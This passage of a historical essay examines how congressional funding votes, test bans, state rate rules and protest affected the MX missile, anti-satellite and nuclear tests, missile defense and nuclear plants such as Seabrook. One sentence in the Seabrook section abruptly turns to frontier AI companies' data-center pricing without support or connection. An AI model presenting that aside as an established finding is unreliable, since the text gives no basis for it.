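Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small single-warhead missile, nicknamed Midgetman, for later. It also played down the window of vulnerability, which had been the main reason for not using those silos. Wertheimer and Mawby regarded the report as a rationalization for building the MX. But moderate Democrats who wanted Midgetman could now support a package that included it, and Aspin and Dicks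 did. Aspin argued that the dispute would never end unless Congress built the missile. Dicks felt that after voting for the freeze he had to support a weapon. In GBH's *Interview with Nicholas Mavroules, 1987* (1987), Mavroules said that the administration had "suckered" them.

Both chambers approved the plan in May, the House by a margin of 53 votes and the Senate by 59–39. AuCoin warned colleagues that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently cancelled after reaching this stage of funding.

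Opposition then grew quickly. On July 20, 1983, an amendment to strike the missile from the defense authorization lost 207–220, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248* (1983). On November 1, an attempt to remove the money from the appropriations bill failed by nine votes, and Congress paid for the first 21 missiles. Mawby said he and others wanted to cancel those missiles the next year. Their allies in Congress "looked at us like we were crazy", because members didn't expect to undo a production decision and the campaigners couldn't promise enough votes.

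### The fence of 1984

For fiscal 1985, Mavroules proposed an amendment meant to win over moderates. Congress would buy no more missiles that year but would call this a moratorium, not the end of the program. The amendment lost 212–218 on May 16, 1984. Six Southern Democrats who had opposed the MX in November now voted for the missile, enough to account for the result, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984). The magazine's roll call also shows five Southerners switching from support to opposition, so the switches nearly cancelled out.

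Soon afterwards the House reversed itself and refused to allow the money's immediate release. Wertheimer remembered three votes in one day, which opponents won by margins of three, two and then one, while both sides searched for absent members. Larry Speakes, the White House spokesman, later blamed missile supporters who had not shown up.

House and Senate negotiators agreed to fence the money for 21 more missiles. Congress set aside $1.5 billion, but the Air Force could not use it until the president reported, after March 1, 1985, that the missiles were in the national interest. The report had to cover basing, arms control and the vulnerability of land-based missiles. Congress then had to pass two joint resolutions, one after the other, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 631* (1984). One dealt with the authorization and the other with the appropriation,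 so each chamber had to vote twice.

This procedure was about as favorable as opponents could have hoped for. Supporters of the missile had to win four votes, and if they lost any of them the money would not be released. The votes concerned only the MX, so members of Congress could stop it without rejecting a whole defense budget.

Opponents of the MX missile lost all four floor votes on it in March 1985. Reagan won the two Senate votes, the first by 55–45. In the House, the Appropriations Committee recommended against the missile 28–26 and the Armed Services Committee supported it 37–8, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MX Foes Get New Hope in Appropriations Panel Vote*. The full House then approved the missile 219–213 on March 26 and 217–210 two days later.

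Between the two House votes, opponents tried to turn the separate decisions on authorization and funding to their advantage. Markey suggested that members could "have it both ways" by voting to authorize the missiles on Tuesday, which would help American negotiators, and against paying for them on Thursday. Senator John Glenn met half a dozen wavering Democrats. He told reporters that the missile could cost more than double the administration's $21 billion estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MX Foes in House Scramble to Sway Votes*. The margin in favor of the missiles was one vote larger on Thursday than on Tuesday.

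Reagan had a better argument that month than in earlier years, because arms talks with the Soviet Union were opening in Geneva. He told members that the talks depended on the MX and brought his chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, back to Washington to lobby them. House Speaker Tip O'Neill, who led the opposition, said Kampelman had persuaded half a dozen Democrats and decided the outcome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985). If six members had switched, opponents would have won the last vote 216–211. The fence had given opponents a favorable procedure, but it also delayed the decision until spring, which let Reagan choose a better time for the vote.

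| House vote | Against the MX | For the MX |
|---|---|---|
| July 20, 1983: strike the authorization | 207 | 220 |
| November 1, 1983: strike the money | 208 | 217 |
| May 16, 1984: moratorium on buying missiles | 212 | 218 |
| March 26, 1985: release fenced money, first vote | 213 | 219 |
| March 28, 1985: release fenced money, second vote | 210 | 217 |

Over these 20 months, the number of representatives voting against the missile barely changed. Opponents had nearly half the House but could not win over the last few members they needed, even after an election.

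### Nunn's cap

By then the campaigners had begun to look for a different goal. They couldn't get Congress to reject the MX entirely, so they would try to limit how many the Air Force could deploy. Mawby also defended the change on strategic grounds, because he thought that 100 or 200 missiles would threaten a first strike against Soviet forces and that 50 would not.

Nunn, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had voted for the 21 missiles in March but objected to putting missiles in fixed silos. In May 1985 he offered an amendment to the next defense authorization that would limit the number in such silos. Time reported that the Republican leader, Robert Dole, realized Nunn had the votes and alerted the White House, which sent the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to negotiate. The Pentagon had asked for 48 more missiles for fiscal 1986. The number fell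 to 21 and finally to 12.

Congress had already approved 42 MX missiles, so the new total was 54. The Air Force could deploy 50 and keep four as spares or for tests. Nunn had been proposing a limit of 40 since March, and the administration had wanted 100.

The Senate passed the amendment 78–20 on May 23. Two days earlier it had voted 42–56 against Gary Hart's amendment to remove all money for producing the missile, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 85* (1985). The difference between those votes shows how many senators would limit the MX but not end it. In the House votes of 1983 and 1984, members with that view mostly had to choose between funding the next batch of missiles and funding none.

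On June 18 the House voted 233–184 for a limit of 40 MX missiles, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 152* (1985). The House provision only expressed the "sense of Congress", while the Senate's limit was binding but, by Mawby's account, lasted just a year. House and Senate negotiators took the Senate's number and made the cap permanent, and it became law in the defense authorization for fiscal 1986.

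Under the permanent cap, anyone who wanted to put a 51st missile in a silo had to persuade Congress to change the law. Nunn's amendment allowed Congress to reconsider if the Air Force found a more mobile and deceptive way to base the missile. McFarlane described the result as "fifty on the way to 100", and the administration kept seeking more missiles. Congress was still voting on MX money in May 1988, when the Senate set aside a proposed cut 61–36, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 553* (1988). But the Air Force never deployed more than 50.

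### Who stopped the other 50 missiles?

Wertheimer and Mawby both called the cap a victory and said it was the first time a president had failed to get a major weapon he wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* described the Senate vote as one of the "extremely rare occasions" on which Congress had tried to sharply curtail a major weapons program already under way. But campaigners had wanted no missiles, and the Air Force put 50 into silos, able to carry 500 warheads in total.

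The military difference was modest. Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that each MX would replace a Minuteman with three warheads, so 50 of them would add 350 warheads to an arsenal of 10,000 to 11,000, a gain he considered "imperceptible". By the same arithmetic, the 50 missiles that Congress blocked would have added another 350. Mawby would reply that the MX was unusually accurate, and that the Soviet Union would worry less about the total than about how many of its silos the missiles could destroy in a first strike.

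The missile's own defects also helped campaigners a lot. By Aspin's count, the Pentagon had considered 34 ways to base it, including hiding it in disguised beer trucks. Wertheimer acknowledged that the December 1982 majority had included members who would have accepted the missile with a better basing plan. Nunn was one of them. He had objected to fixed silos since 1981, and after the cap passed he said he saw the cap as "the end of the MX in fixed silos", not the end of the MX.

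Cost was another reason. An Air Force officer told the Los Angeles Times that members of Congress who usually supported the Pentagon were hearing from constituents who cared more about the budget deficit than about nuclear missiles. The deficit would have put pressure on the MX even without a peace movement. But the coalition was also arguing that the missile cost too much, so some of those constituents may have been responding to its campaign.

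The basing problem doesn't fully explain the cap, though. The Senate had preferred a mobile system to fixed silos by 90–4 in 1981, yet it accepted silos by 59–39 in May 1983 and voted 55–45 for more missiles in March 1985. The objection had existed for years without limiting the program. By 1985 the administration also faced a House that had nearly rejected the missile five times and would vote on it again every year. According to Mawby, Aspin and Dicks accepted a limit of 50 missiles because they feared the alternative was none. Opponents never won a vote for zero missiles, but they made that outcome likely enough to affect the bargaining.

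It is harder to tell how much of that opposition the campaigners created. Of the 210 representatives who voted against the missile on March 28, 187 were Democrats, led by O'Neill. Some would have opposed Reagan's missile without any lobbying. It is safer to say that the campaigners kept the issue alive after each defeat, when members wanted to move on. They had also helped create the basing problem, since local opposition in Utah and Nevada had made it politically difficult to use the only mobile plan that was ready.

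Wertheimer went further and argued that blocking the MX had pushed Reagan toward arms control. By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing cuts of 50 percent in their long-range weapons. Dicks credited the Scowcroft compromise instead. Wertheimer disagreed, arguing that Congress had never carried out the compromise, since the administration got half the MX missiles it wanted and Midgetman was still a long way from deployment. Mawby remarked that everybody can take credit when a president becomes interested in arms control. Neither Wertheimer nor Dicks had evidence about what had changed Reagan's mind.

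## Which other weapons programmes did funding votes stop, and how much was due to protest?

While the MX missile was surviving by a handful of votes, the House was voting against a small missile the Air Force was developing for F-15 fighters to launch at satellites. In December 1985 Congress barred tests of it against objects in space, and the Reagan administration later gave up on testing it. In 1992 Congress used another spending law to halt nuclear testing. But in the 1980s large majorities also refused to cut off money for the Trident II and Pershing II missiles or to freeze spending on missile defense, so a yearly vote was not enough for opponents to win.

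### The anti-satellite test ban

The weapon would hit the satellite with a homing device shaped like a tin can. The device carried no explosive because the collision would be violent enough without one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can*.

In July 1983 Representative John Seiberling of Ohio tried to withhold Air Force research money from all flight tests of anti-satellite weapons until Congress authorized them. He lost 142–275, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 250* (1983).

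The House voted 238–181 for a narrower ban in May 1984, as NZPA-AP's *House votes to cut off cash for combat role* reported. The ban covered only tests against an object in space, and applied only while the Soviet Union kept to a voluntary halt it had begun the year before. The Senate wanted a weaker measure, and the two chambers agreed to bar such tests until March 1, 1985, and then allow up to three. Before any test, the president had to certify that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on these weapons.

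The chambers disagreed again in 1985. In May the Senate rejected a ban proposed by John Kerry, 51–35, and voted 74–9 to allow three more tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon*. In June the House again passed its own ban, sponsored by California Democrat George Brown, by a vote of 229–193.

The House debate was mostly about how the Soviet Union would react, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House*. Les AuCoin, who also opposed the MX, noted that the Soviet Union had run no tests while Congress was holding back American ones. He called this "tacit arms control". Republicans replied that the Soviet Union already had a working weapon and would have no reason to sign a treaty if the United States stopped developing its own. Supporters of the ban also complained that the programme's estimated cost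 had risen from $1.5 billion in 1982 to $4.1 billion.

The Soviet weapon, which AuCoin dismissed as "out of the Stone Age", had a mixed test record. Physics Today reported that John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists counted five successes in seven tests of an early radar-guided version and at least five failures in six tests of a later heat-seeking one.

The White House (1985) sent Congress the required certification on August 20, before the House and Senate had settled their differences. On September 13 the missile destroyed an aging research satellite. This was the weapon's only test against an object in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*.

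In December Congress put the ban into a catch-all spending law for fiscal 1986. Peace Magazine (1986) called it the first significant mutual limit on the superpower arms race since SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons. The Pentagon thought it could get around the ban by aiming the missile at the heat of a star, as it had tried in November 1984. But the magazine argued that such a test differed too much from an attack on a satellite to give the Air Force much confidence in the weapon.

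The House voted 222–197 to renew the ban in August 1986, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 748* (1986), and renewed it again in 1987 by 229–188. In April 1988 Brown tried to extend it indefinitely and lost 197–205. His defeat mattered less by then, because the administration had given up its plans for tests in space and requested no money for them.

The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* said the administration made its decision because earlier votes in Congress had discouraged it. Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the weapon had also had many development problems. Both explanations can be true, because engineers usually need tests to find and fix such problems. The Air Force went on developing other anti-satellite weapons, so Congress had stopped only one design.

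### Why Bush signed the testing moratorium

The House also voted repeatedly in the 1980s to limit underground nuclear tests. In 1987 it voted 234–187 to bar explosions above one kiloton if the Soviet Union stopped its own tests and let Americans install seismic instruments on its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. Such limits did not win a majority in the Senate until 1992.

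On June 4, 1992, the House voted 237–167 to add a one-year moratorium on nuclear weapons tests to the defense authorization bill, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992). The House also put a moratorium in the energy and water bill, which funded the tests. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* on that bill, the White House strongly objected to the moratorium and also objected to a $166 million cut in the president's request for the Superconducting Super Collider. Bush therefore wanted collider money from a bill he might have to veto.

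The Senate Appropriations Committee rewrote the moratorium to allow any test that the president certified as necessary for weapons safety. Bennett Johnston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said that the government planned four or five tests that year and that he believed all but one were for safety. The committee's version might therefore have blocked only one test.

On August 3 Mark Hatfield, a sponsor of the 1982 freeze resolution, proposed a stricter text with the majority leader, George Mitchell, and others. The Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992) prints it in full. The text allowed no tests before July 1, 1993, at most 15 over roughly the next three years, mainly of warheads with new safety features, and none after September 30, 1996. Unlike most riders, it would not expire at the end of the year, because it restricted money from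 "this Act or any other Act", for fiscal 1993 "or for any other fiscal year".

The Senate passed Hatfield's amendment 68–26, with 17 Republicans in favor. Sam Nunn, who wrote the MX cap, supported it despite misgivings about some details. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* attributed the result partly to the end of the Cold War and to Bush's declining influence over his own party. Russia and France had also stopped testing. If any country tested after the 1996 deadline, the ban on American tests would lift.

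The White House had said Bush would veto the bill if it contained this moratorium. He probably had enough support to sustain a veto, because the House majority in June had been well short of two-thirds. But he signed the bill on October 2, a month before the presidential election.

Cornwell (1992), in *Bush signs nuclear test moratorium*, explained Bush's decision to sign as a trade, since Democrats had attached the moratorium to a bill that funded the $8 billion collider in his home state. Bush did not describe it that way in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), but he welcomed the collider money and said the project would support 7,000 jobs before he turned to the testing section. He called that section "highly objectionable" and promised to seek a new law allowing a modest number of tests.

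Two other things made signing easier. The new fiscal year had started the day before, so a veto would have left the agencies covered by the bill without their regular funding. In July, Bush had also adopted his own limits on the purpose, number and size of tests, which narrowed his disagreement with Congress.

Bush lost the election, and Congress cancelled the collider a year later. Bush's successor, Bill Clinton, never used the 15 tests that the law permitted. According to von Hippel (2004), in *Better Active Today than Radioactive Tomorrow*, the full ban took effect in 1996 but lapsed after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Clinton still did not resume testing.

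### The programs that Congress kept funding

Opponents of the submarine-launched Trident II did much worse. In May 1984 Ted Weiss of New York proposed removing all the money to buy it. He lost 93–319, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 634* (1984).

Six days later the House rejected the delay in Pershing II money by 172 votes. The proposal was mild, because the president could have released the money the following April by reporting that the Soviet Union had done nothing to limit its own medium-range missiles.

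The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was Reagan's research program for a shield against nuclear missiles. In June 1985 Nicholas Mavroules, another opponent of the MX, proposed freezing its budget at $1.4 billion and barring tests outside the laboratory. The House rejected this 268–155 (Voteview, *99th Congress > House > Vote 160*, 1985). On the same day it narrowly rejected a smaller cut, from $2.5 billion to $2.1 billion, by 221–195 (Voteview, *99th Congress > House > Vote 162*, 1985). The Senate also rejected two proposed cuts that month, 57–38 and 78–21 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Rejects 'Star Wars' Cuts*).

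| House vote | For the restriction | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1983: bar all anti-satellite flight tests | 142 | 275 |
| May 1984: strike money for Trident II | 93 | 319 |
| May 1984: delay money for Pershing II | 122 | 294 |
| May 1984: bar anti-satellite tests in space | 238 | 181 |
| June 1985: freeze missile-defense spending | 155 | 268 |
| June 1985: trim missile-defense spending | 195 | 221 |
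| June 1985: bar anti-satellite tests in space | 229 | 193 |
| June 1992: halt nuclear tests for a year | 237 | 167 |

The House also cut Reagan's request for missile defense, approving $2.5 billion for fiscal 1986 instead of $3.7 billion. Supporters thought Congress was attacking the program, and the Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition's *A Proposal to Promote the Strategic Defense Initiative* lists this cut of a third as the first sign of trouble. But the lower figure was still nearly 80 percent more than the program had received the year before.

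Later votes followed the same pattern. In 1986 the House voted 239–176 to approve $2.85 billion, a little over half of the $5.3 billion Reagan requested, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. For fiscal 1989 it voted 223–195 for $3.5 billion, $1.5 billion below the request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. Members were willing to slow the program's growth, but the $3.5 billion was still two and a half times the level at which Mavroules had tried to freeze funding.

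### Why tests were easier to stop than weapons

The largest change in these votes came between July 1983 and May 1984, when support for restricting anti-satellite tests rose from 142 votes to 238. The Soviet Union had stopped its own tests between the two votes. That may not explain the whole increase, because the sponsors had also narrowed the ban and made it depend on continued Soviet restraint, and scientists had lobbied for limits. But the House's nuclear testing votes of 1987 and 1992 also made American restraint depend on Soviet or Russian restraint, which gave members an answer to the charge that they were disarming alone.

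This kind of condition did not help when the Soviet Union showed no restraint for the United States to match. The Pershing II amendment also referred to Soviet behavior, but the Soviet Union had already deployed its own medium-range missiles and was keeping them.

A test ban was also easier for members to support than cancelling a weapon. The House bill that barred anti-satellite tests in 1985 still provided $101 million to develop the weapon, so a member could oppose the tests without taking money from the contractors. Mavroules combined his ban on missile-defense tests with a budget freeze, which made it harder for members to support one without the other.

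Doubts among experts were not enough by themselves. In a survey that Peace Magazine reported in 1986, well over half of the physicists funded by the Defense Department thought the proposed missile shield was unworkable. Supporters could answer that more research was needed to find out whether it would work. James Courter, a New Jersey Republican, opposed a later cut, arguing that it would take money from "basic research".

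An existing production line protected the MX after Congress had paid for the first 21 missiles, and probably protected the Pershing II. Existing production explains less about the other cases. Missile defense survived with nothing in production, and Congress stopped nuclear testing even though the government had been testing in Nevada for four decades.

The president's priorities help explain the difference. Missile defense was Reagan's own project, and he kept asking for much more money than Congress would give. He opposed the anti-satellite test ban but accepted it as part of a much larger spending law. Bush objected to the testing moratorium, but he also wanted the collider.

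### What protesters can take credit for

Organized scientists have the clearest claim to credit for the anti-satellite ban. Science lobbyists helped persuade Congress to limit tests of anti-satellite weapons in 1983 and 1984, according to Physics Today's *US test of ASAT dims prospects for comprehensive treaty*. Their larger aim was a treaty banning the weapons, and the successful test of September 1985 set them back.

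Scientists may also have influenced the votes on nuclear testing through their Soviet counterparts. Von Hippel, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, recalls that its officials began meeting Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov in 1983. Velikhov became a key adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev and promoted the Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87. He also got permission for an American environmental group to put seismometers around the Soviet test site. The House's 1987 amendment required both a Soviet halt and American seismic instruments, so the scientists had helped show that its conditions were realistic. Von Hippel took part in these exchanges and had reason to value them, but he describes specific steps that connect the activists to the policy.

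The effect of mass protest is harder to measure. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) examined when the United States was willing to enter talks on long-range nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He used case studies and a multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others, and concluded that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek arms control.

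The study measured willingness to negotiate, not funding votes. Knopf (2018) later summarized his research in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*. He said that protest could put arms control on the agenda but had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. He argued that Reagan had meant to delay talks until he had modernized the American arsenal, and that the freeze campaign got him to negotiate sooner. Knopf had worked against the MX as an intern before he became a scholar.

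Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, found that defense's share of federal spending tended to rise after years with many peace protests, the opposite of what we would expect if protest had restrained spending. He counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of The New York Times from 1975 to 1995 and compared each year's count with the following year's change in defense's share. The standardized coefficient was 0.45, where zero would mean no association. The most likely explanation is that Reagan's buildup provoked the protests and then continued in spite of them.

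Giugni also tested whether protest worked in combination with sympathetic politicians or public opinion, and found no such effect for the peace movement. The only sign of influence was that politicians tended to make more statements in favor of peace after years with more protest. This fits the House's support for a symbolic freeze resolution.

Giugni's test could easily have missed the successes described here. Cancelling the $101 million for the anti-satellite weapon would hardly have changed the total of a $292 billion defense bill. Giugni acknowledged that defense spending was an indirect measure of what the movement wanted. He also had only about 20 yearly observations and did not control for other causes. His results are better evidence that protest failed to reverse the buildup than that it failed to stop any part of it.

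The historian Lawrence Wittner has made the strongest case for the movement. He argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* that the freeze campaign and its counterparts abroad defeated the plans of hawkish officials and forced them toward disarmament. Some of his evidence comes from officials. Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, said the president was "swimming upstream, against the current" of public opinion. Robert Blackwill, who worked for Bush on Europe and the Soviet Union, complained about "the wild beast of public opinion".

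Wittner's account also shows that a movement could affect a weapon even after losing the funding vote. In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option": NATO would not deploy the Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own medium-range missiles. Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners, according to the History News Network. The administration had borrowed it to undercut its critics and didn't expect the Soviet government to agree. But Gorbachev eventually agreed, and a 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing II, a missile the House had refused to delay.

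Other specialists give the movement a smaller role. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's book, one panelist, Patterson, said most top leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear policy and the movement was only one of several important influences on them. Another, Riveles, said he and his colleagues in government had responded to the movement every day, but each side was trying to win over the public. According to a history published by Macmillan, the freeze campaign failed to turn its popularity into concrete policy but pressed Reagan to scale back his ambitions and move toward negotiations.

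The funding record supports these more cautious accounts. Congress paid for most of what Reagan wanted, including the Trident II, the Pershing II, 50 deployed MX missiles and a growing missile-defense program. Protest may even have helped missile defense. Maar argues that launching the program in 1983 let the White House take over the freeze campaign's momentum, because Reagan could offer his own answer to the fear of nuclear war.

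Democrats also seem to have responded to protest more than Republicans did. The draft paper *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (Heaney, 2024) suggests this by comparing party platforms with newspaper coverage of anti-nuclear protest. The House also divided largely by party on anti-satellite tests in 1987, and only three Democratic senators voted against the testing limits in 1992. A movement that mainly persuades Democrats can help win a majority when they control Congress, but it will rarely produce enough votes to override a veto.

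Congress later refused to fund two nuclear weapons projects, although no mass movement had demanded it. The first was the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, or "bunker buster", a bomb that would burrow into the ground before exploding. Congress removed its funding for fiscal 2005, and the George W. Bush administration dropped the nuclear project the following year. The second was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design meant to replace aging warheads without explosive tests. Congress gave it no money for fiscal 2008 or 2009, and the Obama administration then ended it.

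Both projects were still at the study or design stage, so opponents didn't have to shut down a production line. Experts disagreed about whether the country needed either weapon. Arms control groups lobbied against both weapons, but von Hippel wrote in 2004 that the public had assumed the nuclear danger was over and turned to other concerns. The bunker buster's most important opponent was David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the energy and water bill.

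## What worked against nuclear projects that private investors paid for?

Opponents of nuclear power plants could rarely ask Congress to refuse funding, because electric companies raised most of the money themselves. Congress had ended the federal monopoly on reactors in 1954 and let private firms build and own them under a federal license. By the early 1980s, investor-owned electric companies supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. They paid for reactors by selling shares and bonds, and expected to recover the cost from customers.

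Privately funded nuclear projects still needed permission from public bodies. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed each reactor for safety, states decided whether a plant was needed, and state commissions set the prices a utility could charge. Opponents used each of these powers to delay reactors or make them harder to pay for.

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity they had ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). Utilities had already spent about $10 billion on the cancelled reactors. But interest rates were high in those years, demand for electricity was weak and there was a serious accident, so opponents can claim only part of the credit.

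### Safety hearings

Federal licensing included public hearings, where opponents could question a reactor's design. Bupp (1985) argues in *Seabrook* that effective opposition to nuclear power always rested on technical arguments. His main example is a hearing on emergency cooling systems that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, held in 1972 and 1973 because outsiders insisted on it. The hearing lasted 125 days. The Commission then revised its rules, which confirmed the critics' claim that reactors already on order had design defects.

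Utilities had to redesign their plants repeatedly as regulators found more problems. Bupp considers this the basic reason newer reactors cost more than older ones. Critics who proved a defect in a hearing therefore made reactors both safer and more expensive, even if the NRC later licensed them.

Opponents could also go to court, but judges were reluctant to overrule an agency on a technical question. They usually asked only whether the agency had followed proper procedures. An agency that lost could correct its procedures and reach the same decision again, so a victory in court often meant only a delay.

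### California's moratorium

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently. Lawmakers passed the ban as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that voters rejected a few days later. Because the waste problem was still unsolved, the law blocked new reactors by default, and opponents didn't have to win again every year to keep them blocked.

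Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. A federal trial court agreed that federal law preempted the moratorium, but an appeals court reversed that decision. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium.

The justices held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but states could still decide whether a plant was needed and worth its cost. A state therefore could not ban reactors on safety grounds. California's lawmakers had described waste as mainly an economic problem, since a reactor might have to shut down if it ran out of storage space. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to investigate the lawmakers' real motives. They concluded that Congress had left states enough authority for nuclear power to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

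The ruling did not let states regulate how companies built or ran reactors. But the moratorium could discourage investment even before the state rejected an application. Planning and building a plant took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one before filing its first notice with the state. The trial court found that the law had made further spending "an unreasonable risk".

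### How delay bankrupted Seabrook's main owner

In 1972, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the state's largest utility, chose the coastal town of Seabrook as the site for two reactors. It planned to finish them in 1979 and 1981 for about $900 million. The company owned half the project, and Bupp judged that it could afford its $450 million share.

The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, a local group that focused on licensing hearings, argued that the cooling system would harm shellfish and other marine life. The utility planned to draw in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day through a tunnel and return it about 40 degrees warmer.

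A regional administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the tunnels in June 1975, then reversed himself in November 1976, after construction had begun. The NRC withdrew the building permit early the next year. The EPA's national head approved the tunnels in June 1977, and work resumed in August. In February 1978 a federal court overturned his decision because he had relied on evidence that opponents had no chance to challenge. He approved the tunnels again that August, and work started for the third time in just over two years.

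| Date | Estimated cost of Seabrook | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $0.9 billion | Original plan for two reactors |
| 1976 | $2 billion | Dispute over the cooling tunnels |
| March 1979 | $2.6 billion | The utility tries to sell part of its share |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion | Design changes after Three Mile Island |
| End of 1981 | $3.6 billion | Construction continues |
| Late 1982 | $5.25 billion | Mainly added interest |
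| March 1984 | $10.1 billion | Builder's estimate; the utility said $6.9 billion at most |

Bupp calls the three-year dispute over the tunnels extremely costly. But the cost estimate had reached $2 billion before the NRC first withdrew the permit, so the stoppages caused at most part of the increase.

Delay was expensive because a utility had to keep paying interest on the money it had borrowed. A nuclear plant could cost more than $1 billion and take 8 to 14 years to build, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984). Regulators traditionally let a company charge customers only for plants that were "used and useful", meaning in operation. Until a plant was running, the company had to pay the interest from other income or borrow more and pay interest on that too, so the total cost rose even when construction had stopped.

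New Hampshire's regulators at first made an exception for Seabrook and let the utility charge customers for "construction work in progress", or CWIP. They approved a 20 percent rate increase, half of it because of the project, and customers were angry. The legislature voted to ban such charges, but Governor Meldrim Thomson vetoed the bill. His opponent in the 1978 election, Hugh Gallen, campaigned with bumper stickers that read "Whip CWIP" and won.

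Gallen signed a new ban, effective May 7, 1979, that barred utilities from charging for any construction project until the project was serving customers. People could support the ban to keep their electric bills down, whatever they thought about nuclear safety. The ban worked because the state controlled the utility's prices. Frontier AI companies set their own prices, so no commission can stop them from charging current customers for data centers that aren't yet running.

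The utility decided in March 1979 that it could no longer afford its half of Seabrook. Several other power companies were interested in buying part of it. Late that month, an accident damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and most of that interest disappeared. The utility was left with about 35 percent of the project.

By 1980 the company was financially weak. Its operations brought in $48 million that year, but it owed $62 million in interest. It reported a $60 million profit instead of a $12 million loss because accounting rules let it count $72 million it had not received, as a notional return on the unfinished plant. It still paid $48 million in dividends.

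Bupp argues that the company could have survived cancelling its share of Seabrook in 1980, and blames its managers for carrying on. Figures in a New Hampshire Supreme Court ruling (1988) support him. The company had spent $214 million on the first reactor when the ban took effect, and $1.77 billion by the end of 1987. So it spent nearly nine-tenths of the money after it knew that customers would pay nothing for the reactor until it was running.

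By 1984 the company had run short of cash. It stopped paying dividends and halted construction for about three months, until the state's supreme court let it borrow $425 million through bonds at 17 percent interest. It finished the first reactor in mid-1986 and never completed the second.

Massachusetts then delayed the reactor's opening. Federal rules required communities within 10 miles to take part in evacuation planning, and Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for the six in his state. He said no plan could work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Claims Bankruptcy as Seabrook Delays Mount*. Regulators had recently calculated the company's cost of debt at 15.28 percent. At that rate, $1.77 billion would cost about $270 million a year, more than half of the company's annual sales of about $470 million.

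In August 1987 the utility asked for an emergency rate increase of 15 percent, and in October it defaulted on its bonds. The New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled on January 26, 1988, that the ban made no exception for emergencies. It pointed out that regulators had already allowed investors a higher return because they bore the risk that the plant might never run, which means the ban had raised the company's cost of capital. The court saw the request to shift that risk back to customers as a "bailout". Two days after the ruling, the company filed for bankruptcy, the first major investor-owned utility to do so since the Great Depression.

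The company gave three reasons for its bankruptcy: the size of its investment, the delay in getting an operating license, and the ban on charging customers for unfinished plants. Opponents had contributed to the delay and the ban, but they did not stop the reactor, which started up in June 1990. The project had cost $6.6 billion.

Northeast Utilities agreed to buy the bankrupt utility for $2.3 billion. The deal allowed average rate increases of 5.5 percent a year for seven years, according to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Richards* (1991). Those increases compound to about 45 percent. Customers still had to pay for the plant once it was finished, though they had avoided paying for it during construction.

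### How much of the decline did opponents cause?

Utilities gave the Energy Information Administration five main reasons for their 100 cancellations, often citing more than one for the same reactor. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half, trouble raising money to 44, and changing regulations or licensing delays to 37. Utilities cancelled 18 at least partly because other kinds of power plant had become cheaper. States blocked only six by refusing to certify them.

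The agency warned that the stated reason for cancelling a plant was not necessarily the real one. It also thought that regulatory trouble alone could not justify a cancellation, but could raise costs and lengthen construction enough to make the plant uneconomic. Opponents probably had most of their effect in this indirect way, so counting only the six refusals understates their influence.

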